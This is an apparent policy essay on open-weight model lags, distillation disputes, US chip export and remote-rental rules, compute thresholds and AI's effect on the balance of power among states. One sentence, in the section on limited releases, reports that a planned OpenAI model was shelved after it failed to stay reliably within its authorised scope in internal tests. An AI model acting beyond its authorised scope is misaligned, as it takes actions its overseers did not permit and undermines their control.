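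The effect has limits, however. K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a private Artificial Analysis test of long office tasks, which K3's developers could not have practised on as easily as a public one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try to optimise its setup for them. A lag of four to seven months seems a reasonable working estimate for an ability that the leading companies already sell, with longer lags for the most difficult technical work.

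### Distillation

This lag may be short partly because followers train their models on the output of the leaders' models. In the textbook form of distillation, a small "student" model is trained to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so an outside developer has to write many prompts, collect the answers and train the student to predict them. The developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts or to create new practice tasks.

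A worked answer contains much more information than a grade. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and be graded only on whether the final result was right, so it needs many attempts to find a good method. The teacher's developer has already paid for that search, and a student model trained on the teacher's answers can start from the results. The student still needs a good base model, though, and will rarely surpass its teacher through imitation alone.

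AI companies regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but doing this to a competitor's model without permission is controversial. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

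Buying answers on this scale is cheap. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges returned an average of 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5, that would cost about $390,000. Answers ten times as long would cost $3.9 million, less than 3% of MiniMax's spending on R&D compute for a year. But 26 billion tokens is less than 0.2% of the text Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Distillation on this scale can improve a model's skills in post-training but cannot supply its general knowledge, so a developer still has to pay for pre-training or download a base model.

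Anthropic's accusations have grown since then. In June it told two American senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September its count had reached nearly 200 million exchanges, which it attributed to several Chinese developers. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

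The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the Chinese models gained from them. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it competes with these companies and wants tighter limits on their access to chips, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are consistent with some outside help. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4 had about six and a half months earlier, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. That is a larger gain than even the highest estimate of algorithmic progress would explain. However, Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and Grok 4 may have been inefficient, or K2.5 may have been unusually well tuned to the tests.

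Better evidence came in the autumn, after the American companies had added safeguards against distillation. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because of these safeguards, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. One source said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If so, distillation matters to both companies, but losing one source of models to distill slows their work without stopping it.

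New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month, which makes the two causes hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects obstacles to distillation to mostly hurt post-training and the smaller releases that depend on it, and a shortage of computing power to hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

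### The dispute over open weights

K3's launch also started a political argument about whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. Reports emerged around 20 July that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

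Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes an economic case and a security case for open weights. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and they protect customers from depending on a single supplier. The signatories accept that nobody can recall a published model, but they argue that defenders need access to comparable tools and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. On distillation, they want the law to deal with unlawful extraction without restricting the technique itself. Many of the signatories would gain commercially from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run these models, and cloud companies rent those chips out.

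Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the full statement, published by Anthropic, he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, which he thinks should be tested case by case.

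The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it hard to accept the complaint about distillation from an industry that has been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. That is a fair criticism of the companies' consistency, but it does not affect how much distillation helps a follower.

The United States had not imposed a general ban by mid-October. It also had not put any of the accused developers on its trade blacklist for distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Companies took most of the action. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing conversation history, which had been one way to extract the model's reasoning.

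The more direct threat to open releases came from China. On 16 October two ministries proposed requiring developers to have a licence to export the weights of a model if it used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten. K3 is over the size limit, but the proposal exempts weights that are already public. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rule becomes final. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover access through websites and programming interfaces. Foreign customers could keep using the best Chinese models but might no longer be able to own copies.

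### Dependence on somebody else's release

These proposals strengthen the objection that anyone who downloads or distils a model depends on another organisation to train it and make it available. A downloader gets the finished weights but usually not the training data or code, so it does not learn how to make the next model. If releases stopped, it would keep the model it had but fall behind as others trained better ones.

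Developers have commercial reasons to stop releasing their models' weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, according to Epoch AI's list of models. MiniMax and Z.ai were spending several times their revenue on R&D compute, and investors may not pay for free models indefinitely. Moonshot has already raised its price per million output tokens from $4 for K2.6 to $15 for K3.

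Distillation can add another layer of dependence. If Moonshot relies on Claude's answers for part of its progress, then a company that downloads Kimi also relies indirectly on Anthropic. Better defences against distillation at a few American companies could slow the release of models like Kimi for users all over the world, most of whom have never distilled anything.

The usual reply is that only one developer has to publish a model for it to become widely available. Any number of people can copy a published file, and neither the developer nor its government can later remove every copy. Suppose five developers can each train a model with a given ability, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With a 50% chance each, it is 97%. A policy of keeping an ability closed has to stop every developer that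 reaches it from publishing, and the number of such developers grows as training gets cheaper.

But their decisions are not fully independent. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so a single licensing rule in Beijing could affect nearly all of them. In the example, if one ministry decides for all five and has a 20% chance of allowing publication, the chance of a release is only 20%. The reply is more convincing when the potential releasers work in different countries and have different reasons to publish. It would also become more convincing over time, since a developer outside China could eventually afford to train a model as good as K3 and publish it.

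The reply is strongest for abilities that are already public. Even if every developer stopped publishing, people who have downloaded K3 could keep running it and training it further, and better chips would make that cheaper each year. A government that only needs a model at K3's level can therefore plan on having one, but a government that expects to download a model close to the frontier in 2028 is relying on decisions that Moonshot, its investors and officials in Beijing have not yet made.

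## In what sense frontier training is a national resource

A government that does not want to depend on models released by others can try to have one trained at home. People often say that frontier training happens only at "national level", by which they may mean that only a state can pay for the training, that only states or their companies own the machines, or that a state decides who may use those machines. At present, companies pay more than states do, companies in two countries own most of the machines, and the United States has considerable but incomplete control over who can use them.

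### What states and companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of this pays for data centres and their chips. The table compares the total with some past and present public programmes. The figures for Apollo and the Manhattan Project are rough conversions into today's money.

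| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Planned investment by the four US companies | 2026 | $725 billion |
| Apollo programme | 1960–1973 | about $300 billion |
| OpenAI's computing commitments | 2026 | about $50 billion |
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | about $35 billion |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories" | several years, announced in 2025 | €20 billion |
| India's national AI programme | five years from 2024 | about $1.2 billion |

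The four companies plan to spend the equivalent of more than 2% of American GDP. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA's whole budget was about 0.75% in the mid-1960s.

However, the $725 billion also pays for search engines, office software, online shops and cloud services for other businesses. A frontier model's final training run costs roughly a billion dollars, which any rich country could afford, and the latest American aircraft carrier cost about $13 billion. Supporting a whole frontier laboratory is much harder, because OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 alone are close to South Korea's annual defence budget. Only the largest states could pay that much from taxes every year, and so far they have left the funding to investors.

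### What an American "Manhattan Project" could add

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation to Congress. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated that a national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by two years. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a two-year gain would mean a training run about 25 times larger than the largest otherwise expected by that date.

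A government could get such a lead by buying new chips or by taking over existing ones, but a rough calculation suggests that buying would not be enough. Suppose it spent $240 billion in a year, about the same share of GDP as NASA at its peak, and 60% of that went on racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips at $4 million each. It would get 36,000 racks with 2.6 million chips, together about as fast as 6.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, about 35 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest companies' training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size in the autumn of 2027, about 2.2 years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. A government that ordered its chips today would be unlikely to finish sooner.

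Taking over existing chips would help more, because they are spread over so many users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so each had 7–10% on average. If about three-quarters of the world's total is in the United States, the US government could requisition all the American chips and have 7 to 11 times as much computing power as the average frontier laboratory. That is equivalent to 15 to 18 months of growth. But the chips are in many places, and banks, hospitals and online shops would lose the computing power they now rent.

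The 2.6 million chips in the example would also need more than five gigawatts of electricity. A government could speed up permits for power lines and generators, which a company cannot do. A state would generally contribute more to such a project through its legal powers than through its money.

### Who owns the machines

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, China had about 15%, and all other countries together had about 10%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of large clusters. China's share appeared to rise from 20% in early 2019 to 40% in early 2022 before falling again, but the data for those years are so patchy that the rise may not be real.

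Companies own most of these machines, about 85% of the total in 2025, so a government that wants to train a large model usually has to ask a company for the chips, even in the United States. The country figures are also based on where a machine is located, not on who owns or uses it. A data centre in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company and be used mainly by a Chinese one.

The largest operating AI data center in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Its capacity of about 946 megawatts is enough to power roughly 675,000 H100s. By comparison, Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer and one of the largest in Europe for open science, has 10,752 Nvidia chips of the same generation.

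Ownership is therefore concentrated in two countries, but others can still train a capable model. Two recent European models show what a developer can build with about 4,000 chips.

### Apertus

In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a pair of language models. The two federal technical universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, developed them with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs the Alps supercomputer. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The training run took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

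The usual formula gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of just under 30%. Renting the same GPU-hours at the H100 price of late November 2026 would cost about $18 million. That excludes the cost of experiments and the salaries of a core team of 17, about 70 other contributors and the supercomputing centre's engineers. Still, $18 million is a modest sum for a national research programme.

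The supercomputing centre had built Alps for many kinds of science, such as climate simulation, and had to adapt it. Coles and colleagues report that the speed of early runs varied unpredictably. Engineers moved the 63 terabytes of training data from hard disks to faster storage because thousands of chips were trying to read it at once. They also wrote special code for one component of the network that had stopped jobs from starting. Programs checking websites from the centre once sent so many requests that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack and raised the alarm. To meet the release deadline, the centre temporarily moved machines from other parts of Alps to the project.

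The developers prioritized openness and legal compliance over the highest scores. They published the training data and code along with the weights, so other researchers can reproduce the training, which is impossible with most open-weight models. They excluded documents whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when an older archive contained them. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English.

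In its developers' own tests, Apertus is the strongest fully open model on multilingual benchmarks and sometimes beats models whose developers publish only the weights. But it was far from the frontier when it was released. Grok 4, released two months earlier, had used about 80 times as much training compute. Apertus was closer in scale to Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on a similar amount of text more than a year before. So a rich country of nine million people can train a useful general model with public money and keep the knowledge of how to do it, but the model will trail the leading ones by some distance.

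### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, a Paris company, has gone further with private money. In October 2026 it released the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4. The company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives 3,800 chips. The two also give different figures for active parameters per token, 49 billion and 52 billion.

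Neither article gives the training compute, but these figures allow an estimate. Two months on 4,000 chips is about 5.8 million GPU-hours, slightly less than Apertus needed, but each chip is about two and a half times as fast as those used for Apertus. At 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the run would have used about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers could double that estimate, while poor utilisation could reduce it to 1.0 × 10²⁵.

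| | Apertus 70B | Mistral Large 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2025 | October 2026 | July 2025 |
| Developer | Swiss public institutions | French company | US company |
| Chips | up to 4,096 | 3,800–4,000 | not estimated here |
| GPU-hours | over 6 million | about 5.8 million | not estimated here |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0–3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

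Renting the chips for Mistral's training run would have cost between $22 million and $55 million, based on B200 prices in April and late November. Buying them would cost about $220 million at the price of GB300 racks, not including buildings and power. A medium-sized state could easily afford either, although these estimates exclude Mistral's staff, its experiments and the reinforcement learning that followed.

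After launching a preview on 6 October, Mistral spent three more weeks on that last stage, reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on a test of work in a computer terminal from 28% to 41%. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company published the improved weights at the end of the month. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It led two coding tests by narrow margins and was one point behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on a third.

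Lautier reports, however, that Large 4 came only fifth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's general index. Mistral published a blind comparison in which graders preferred Large 4's coding answers to those of three leading Chinese models, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's answers to Large 4's 78% of the time. Europe therefore has a developer that can compete with the best Chinese companies in some areas, using a similar amount of computing power, but not with the American leaders.

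Both projects also depend on the American company Nvidia, whose chips power Alps and Mistral's data centres. Engineers from Nvidia and the American computer maker HPE contributed to the Apertus engineering paper. The Swiss government and a French company could decide for themselves to train a model only because the United States was willing to let them have the chips.

### American control over chips

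The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules, which require a seller to get a licence before sending a listed chip to a restricted country. The rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Almost all leading AI chips are made this way, so the US government can block a sale between two foreign companies.

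The government has repeatedly changed how far it uses this power. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and left even Switzerland out of the most trusted group. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including a control on exports of model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Policy on sales to China has also varied. The administration allowed some exports of the older H200 chip case by case but continued to bar Blackwell chips.

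Other countries have some control too, because chip factories need machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. China is trying to escape this dependence by making its own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, China's supply may reach 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about a million made abroad, while demand is well over 5 million. Most of these chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so the shortage of computing power is proportionally greater than the shortage of chips.

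### Chinese companies that rent abroad

For years, Chinese companies could avoid the export controls by renting chips abroad. A data centre in Indonesia or Malaysia bought the chips legally, and a Chinese customer used them over the internet. In October 2023 BIS banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say that this included rented computing power. It had told the industry for years that selling computing time was not an export, since the customer received no chip, software or technology.

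The reported deals are large. In an early one, worth around $100 million, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia through Oracle, an American company. If those are B300-class chips, they are as fast as about 250,000 H100s. If they were all in one cluster, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than 90 days.

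European companies have joined the trade. The British neocloud Nscale has about $3 billion in compute leases with Chinese customers, including 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia for Tencent, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources.

The evidence about Moonshot is more contested. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the company was using GB300 servers in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not comment at the time. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company later discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, though no source said that it had reached a deal. Two sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve users, and a third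 knew that it was also interested in training clusters.

Chinese customers pay more because of the controls. One source said the European operators wanted 30% to 50% more upfront from Moonshot than from other customers, as insurance against a future ban. The difference is much greater inside China. Bloomberg reported in November that Moonshot had rented 32 servers with banned B300 chips there in contracts worth 432 million yuan. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* puts the implied value of each server at roughly 350% above the American rate. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) notes that Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, servers of this type normally hold eight chips, so the contracts covered about 256, less than a fifth of what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need to finish in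 90 days.

Export controls can therefore slow a company down without shutting it out. The largest known training runs for released Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth as much as Grok 4's. Lack of capital probably explains some of that difference, because MiniMax and Z.ai could not have paid for a run the size of Grok 4's even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

### The November 2026 rule

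BIS restricted overseas renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. It applies to data centres that already have their chips, so an operator needs permission before it starts renting above the limit to a Chinese customer. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

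The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals about 758 H100s or 223 B300s. At 35% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They would take almost five months to train DeepSeek-V3 and more than a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power abroad to adapt a model or serve a modest number of users, but not enough to train a new flagship model quickly.

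A company could try to stay below the limit by renting small amounts of computing power in many places. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" together, including sites that share work over digital connections. It is less clear how an inspector would detect that a tenant had used one of the low-communication training methods to combine machines from independent operators. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

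Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip seller must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including for Chinese ownership. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A January 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large training runs.

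BIS also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia much more easily than a Malaysian one can. In this way, a measure against China can also reduce other countries' chances of owning their own machines.

The rule immediately affected at least one deal. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to customers from outside China. Tom's Hardware reports that the instruction was verbal and exempted existing contracts.

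The rule might not survive a court challenge. BIS (2026) describes it as aligning remote access with existing controls, and maintains that some overseas renting has been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had campaigned for a new law to give it authority over remote access. A company challenging the rule could cite this as evidence that BIS lacked that authority.

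That law, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license and punish. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the Senate still had not passed it in mid-November. The AI Overwatch Act may become law first. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that a Senate committee chairman agreed on 3 December to add that act to the annual defence bill. The act includes provisions against remote access and would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It was not yet law, but its chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

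### Compute thresholds in the law

Governments can also regulate training runs. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the weights and report major incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later rounds of training. Companies that train models above this threshold must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

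Both laws impose duties on developers above a certain size, but neither requires permission to train a model. China's proposal to license exports of large models' weights would go further, though it too would apply after training.

Legislators chose training compute for regulatory thresholds because a developer can calculate it before a run starts and because it costs too much to hide easily. But as training methods become more efficient, compute becomes a less reliable measure of danger. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer in 2026 can match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023 with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is one twenty-seventh of the European threshold and would cost about $600,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A group that wants only 2023 capabilities would no longer attract a regulator's attention.

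Growing budgets also push more models past the thresholds. Epoch AI projects that about 30 will have passed California's by the start of 2027, compared with one in February 2025. Large 4 probably exceeds the European threshold, though it is far from the most capable model in the world. A regulator who raises the threshold to focus on the leaders will miss even more of the smaller models that have caught up with earlier models.

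The limit on overseas renting will weaken for the same reason, even though it counts chips instead of operations. If methods keep improving threefold a year, by late 2028 a Chinese company could use 758 H100s for 90 days to train a model that would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. This is close to the largest known runs behind released Chinese models in 2026. BIS can lower the limit, but a lower limit would also restrict more ordinary business customers. The European Commission can also change its threshold, or designate a smaller model individually if it knows the model exists.

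### Limited releases of the strongest models

In 2026 companies themselves began to restrict who could use their most powerful models. On 1 September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and it later extended access to paying users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Google gave only selected customers access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of September. OpenAI shelved the planned public release of Astra's successor after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

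These restrictions limit what renting can achieve. A customer with enough money can buy computing time from dozens of companies, but only OpenAI can sell access to the unrestricted version of Astra. Outsiders who cannot query that version also cannot distil it.

Governments have some influence over these decisions. In June 2026, an American order made Anthropic switch off two models. Other governments have obtained access by cooperating with developers. Britain's AISI tested Astra before its release with the cyber safeguards turned off, according to The Next Web. In Europe, Mistral gave government authorities and security companies about three weeks with Large 4 before it published the weights. A state without a frontier developer can therefore see a powerful model early, but it depends on the goodwill of the company and, increasingly, of the company's home government.

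A developer can keep an ability scarce in this way only until someone else releases a model that has it. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, or somewhat longer on the hardest cyber tasks, governments and software companies will not have long to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

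## Whether cheaper training spreads power among more states

A state that gets a powerful model half a year after its rivals gains an ability but may not rise in rank. The fourth premise of the argument, that power spreads once capable models do, is about rank. Scholars of international relations describe the distribution of power by its polarity, the number of states in the top rank. A world with one such state is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with more multipolar. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz ranked states by their combined score on population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence, so in his account one strength alone cannot put a state in the top rank.

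Polarity depends on how states' power compares, so if every army became twice as effective, the number of poles would stay the same. Nuclear weapons show that an ability can spread without power spreading in the same way. By 1998 eight states had them (counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal), yet most scholars described the world as unipolar. The weapons still matter to the smaller states that have them. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, is far from being a top-ranked power, but its arsenal makes invading it far more dangerous.

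People who expect cheaper training to produce a multipolar world usually reason that it will let more actors train capable models and so make more actors powerful. Many of those actors are companies or private groups, which don't count towards polarity unless a government can direct them. For states, the argument also assumes that a state's own level of ability matters more than its distance from the leader, that owning a model is enough to benefit from it, and that being ahead doesn't itself help a state get further ahead. Supporters of the argument seldom mention these assumptions.

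### Tasks and contests

Many government uses of AI require only a fixed level of ability. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video. The software has to recognise objects in images, much as in labelling holiday photographs. A country whose system does this well enough loses little if a rival's does it slightly better.

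Cheap models could narrow some military gaps by helping countries replace soldiers with machines. Horowitz points out that rich countries with small populations or high labour costs, such as Australia, Canada and many European states, often struggle to find recruits, so they have a strong reason to do this. Israel was already funding software to predict rocket launches when he wrote.

In a contest, by contrast, the outcome depends on each side's capability relative to the other's. An attacker who gets better at finding flaws in software gains nothing if the defender improves by the same amount. Even a small lead can decide a long contest. A side that wins 55% of single engagements has about an 84% chance of winning most of a series of 101, if the engagements are independent. Falling costs improve the leader's models as well as the follower's (the performance effect), so they don't automatically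 give the follower an advantage.

A country that uses AI to automate its offices and factories gets richer whatever its rivals do, but it gains economic power relative to them only if it grows faster. If one economy is five times the size of another and AI adds 10% to each, both countries are better off but the ratio between them stays the same. For cheaper training to create more major powers, the countries that are behind would have to gain proportionally more than the leaders. They might, because they can copy what the leaders paid to discover, but a lower price for everyone does not ensure it.

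### What armed forces have to pay and change

States with access to the same technology often benefit from it very unequally. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains this by the financial cost and organisational difficulty of adopting a military innovation. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether commercial firms already make the technology. The organisational difficulty depends on how far a military must change what it regards as its main job, and on whether the change threatens its highest-status officers.

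| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low financial cost | Spreads quickly, with a short advantage for the first user | Favours adaptable forces, including small or new ones |
| High financial cost | Favours rich states that are already powerful | Few adopters, with a long advantage for the first |

Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required much organisational change. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and at first wanted carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier operations and failed. By 2018, China had been trying for two decades and was only just becoming competent.

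States with the same technology did not benefit equally on land either. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and use its army quickly. Other states then reorganised their armies to do the same.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI but left open whether AI would narrow or widen the gaps between armed forces. A trained model is software, which is easy to copy, and commercial demand usually makes a technology spread faster. If AI spread this way, companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or close followers, and the military gaps would narrow. But if only the richest states and companies could afford the computing power, or if the most important uses came from secret military research, the existing powers would pull further ahead.

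Anyone can now download a capable model for free, but training a frontier model or running any large model on a national scale is still very expensive. How much AI disrupts a military organisation also varies, even within a single air force. Software that tags drone footage threatens nobody's career, but swarms of cheap drones could replace the crewed aircraft whose pilots dominate the service. Horowitz blames resistance to this kind of change for the American failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself.

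If he is right, cheap models will help adaptable states most, whatever their size, and a great power could fall behind its rivals even if its models are better. But his article is about systems built for one task. Current models take instructions in plain language and may require less staff retraining, though commanders would still have to test them and decide when to trust them.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also distinguishes between having powerful AI and using it. It considers what would happen if the United States or China built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. That country would still have to turn its systems into wealth, influence or military strength, and do so more cheaply than it could by other means. CNAS warns that this could sometimes be unworkable.

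### The number of copies

Two states with the same model can also differ in how many copies they can run. Suppose both download Kimi K3, and 64 chips can run 260 copies at once. A state with 10,000 suitable chips could run about 40,000 copies, while a state with a million could run about 4 million. The 260 is an assumption, but the second state could run a hundred times as many copies whatever the true figure is.

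Better software does not close this gap. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did almost 1.8 times as much work. Both states benefit from this, so the one with 10,000 chips can still run only a hundredth as many copies as the other.

Running more copies of a model is most useful for work that divides easily, such as checking millions of lines of code for flaws. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large investors could use their extra capacity for defence even after everyone's models had reached the same performance ceiling. Extra copies matter less when one success is enough, so 40,000 may be plenty for an intelligence service that wants a single way into a rival's network.

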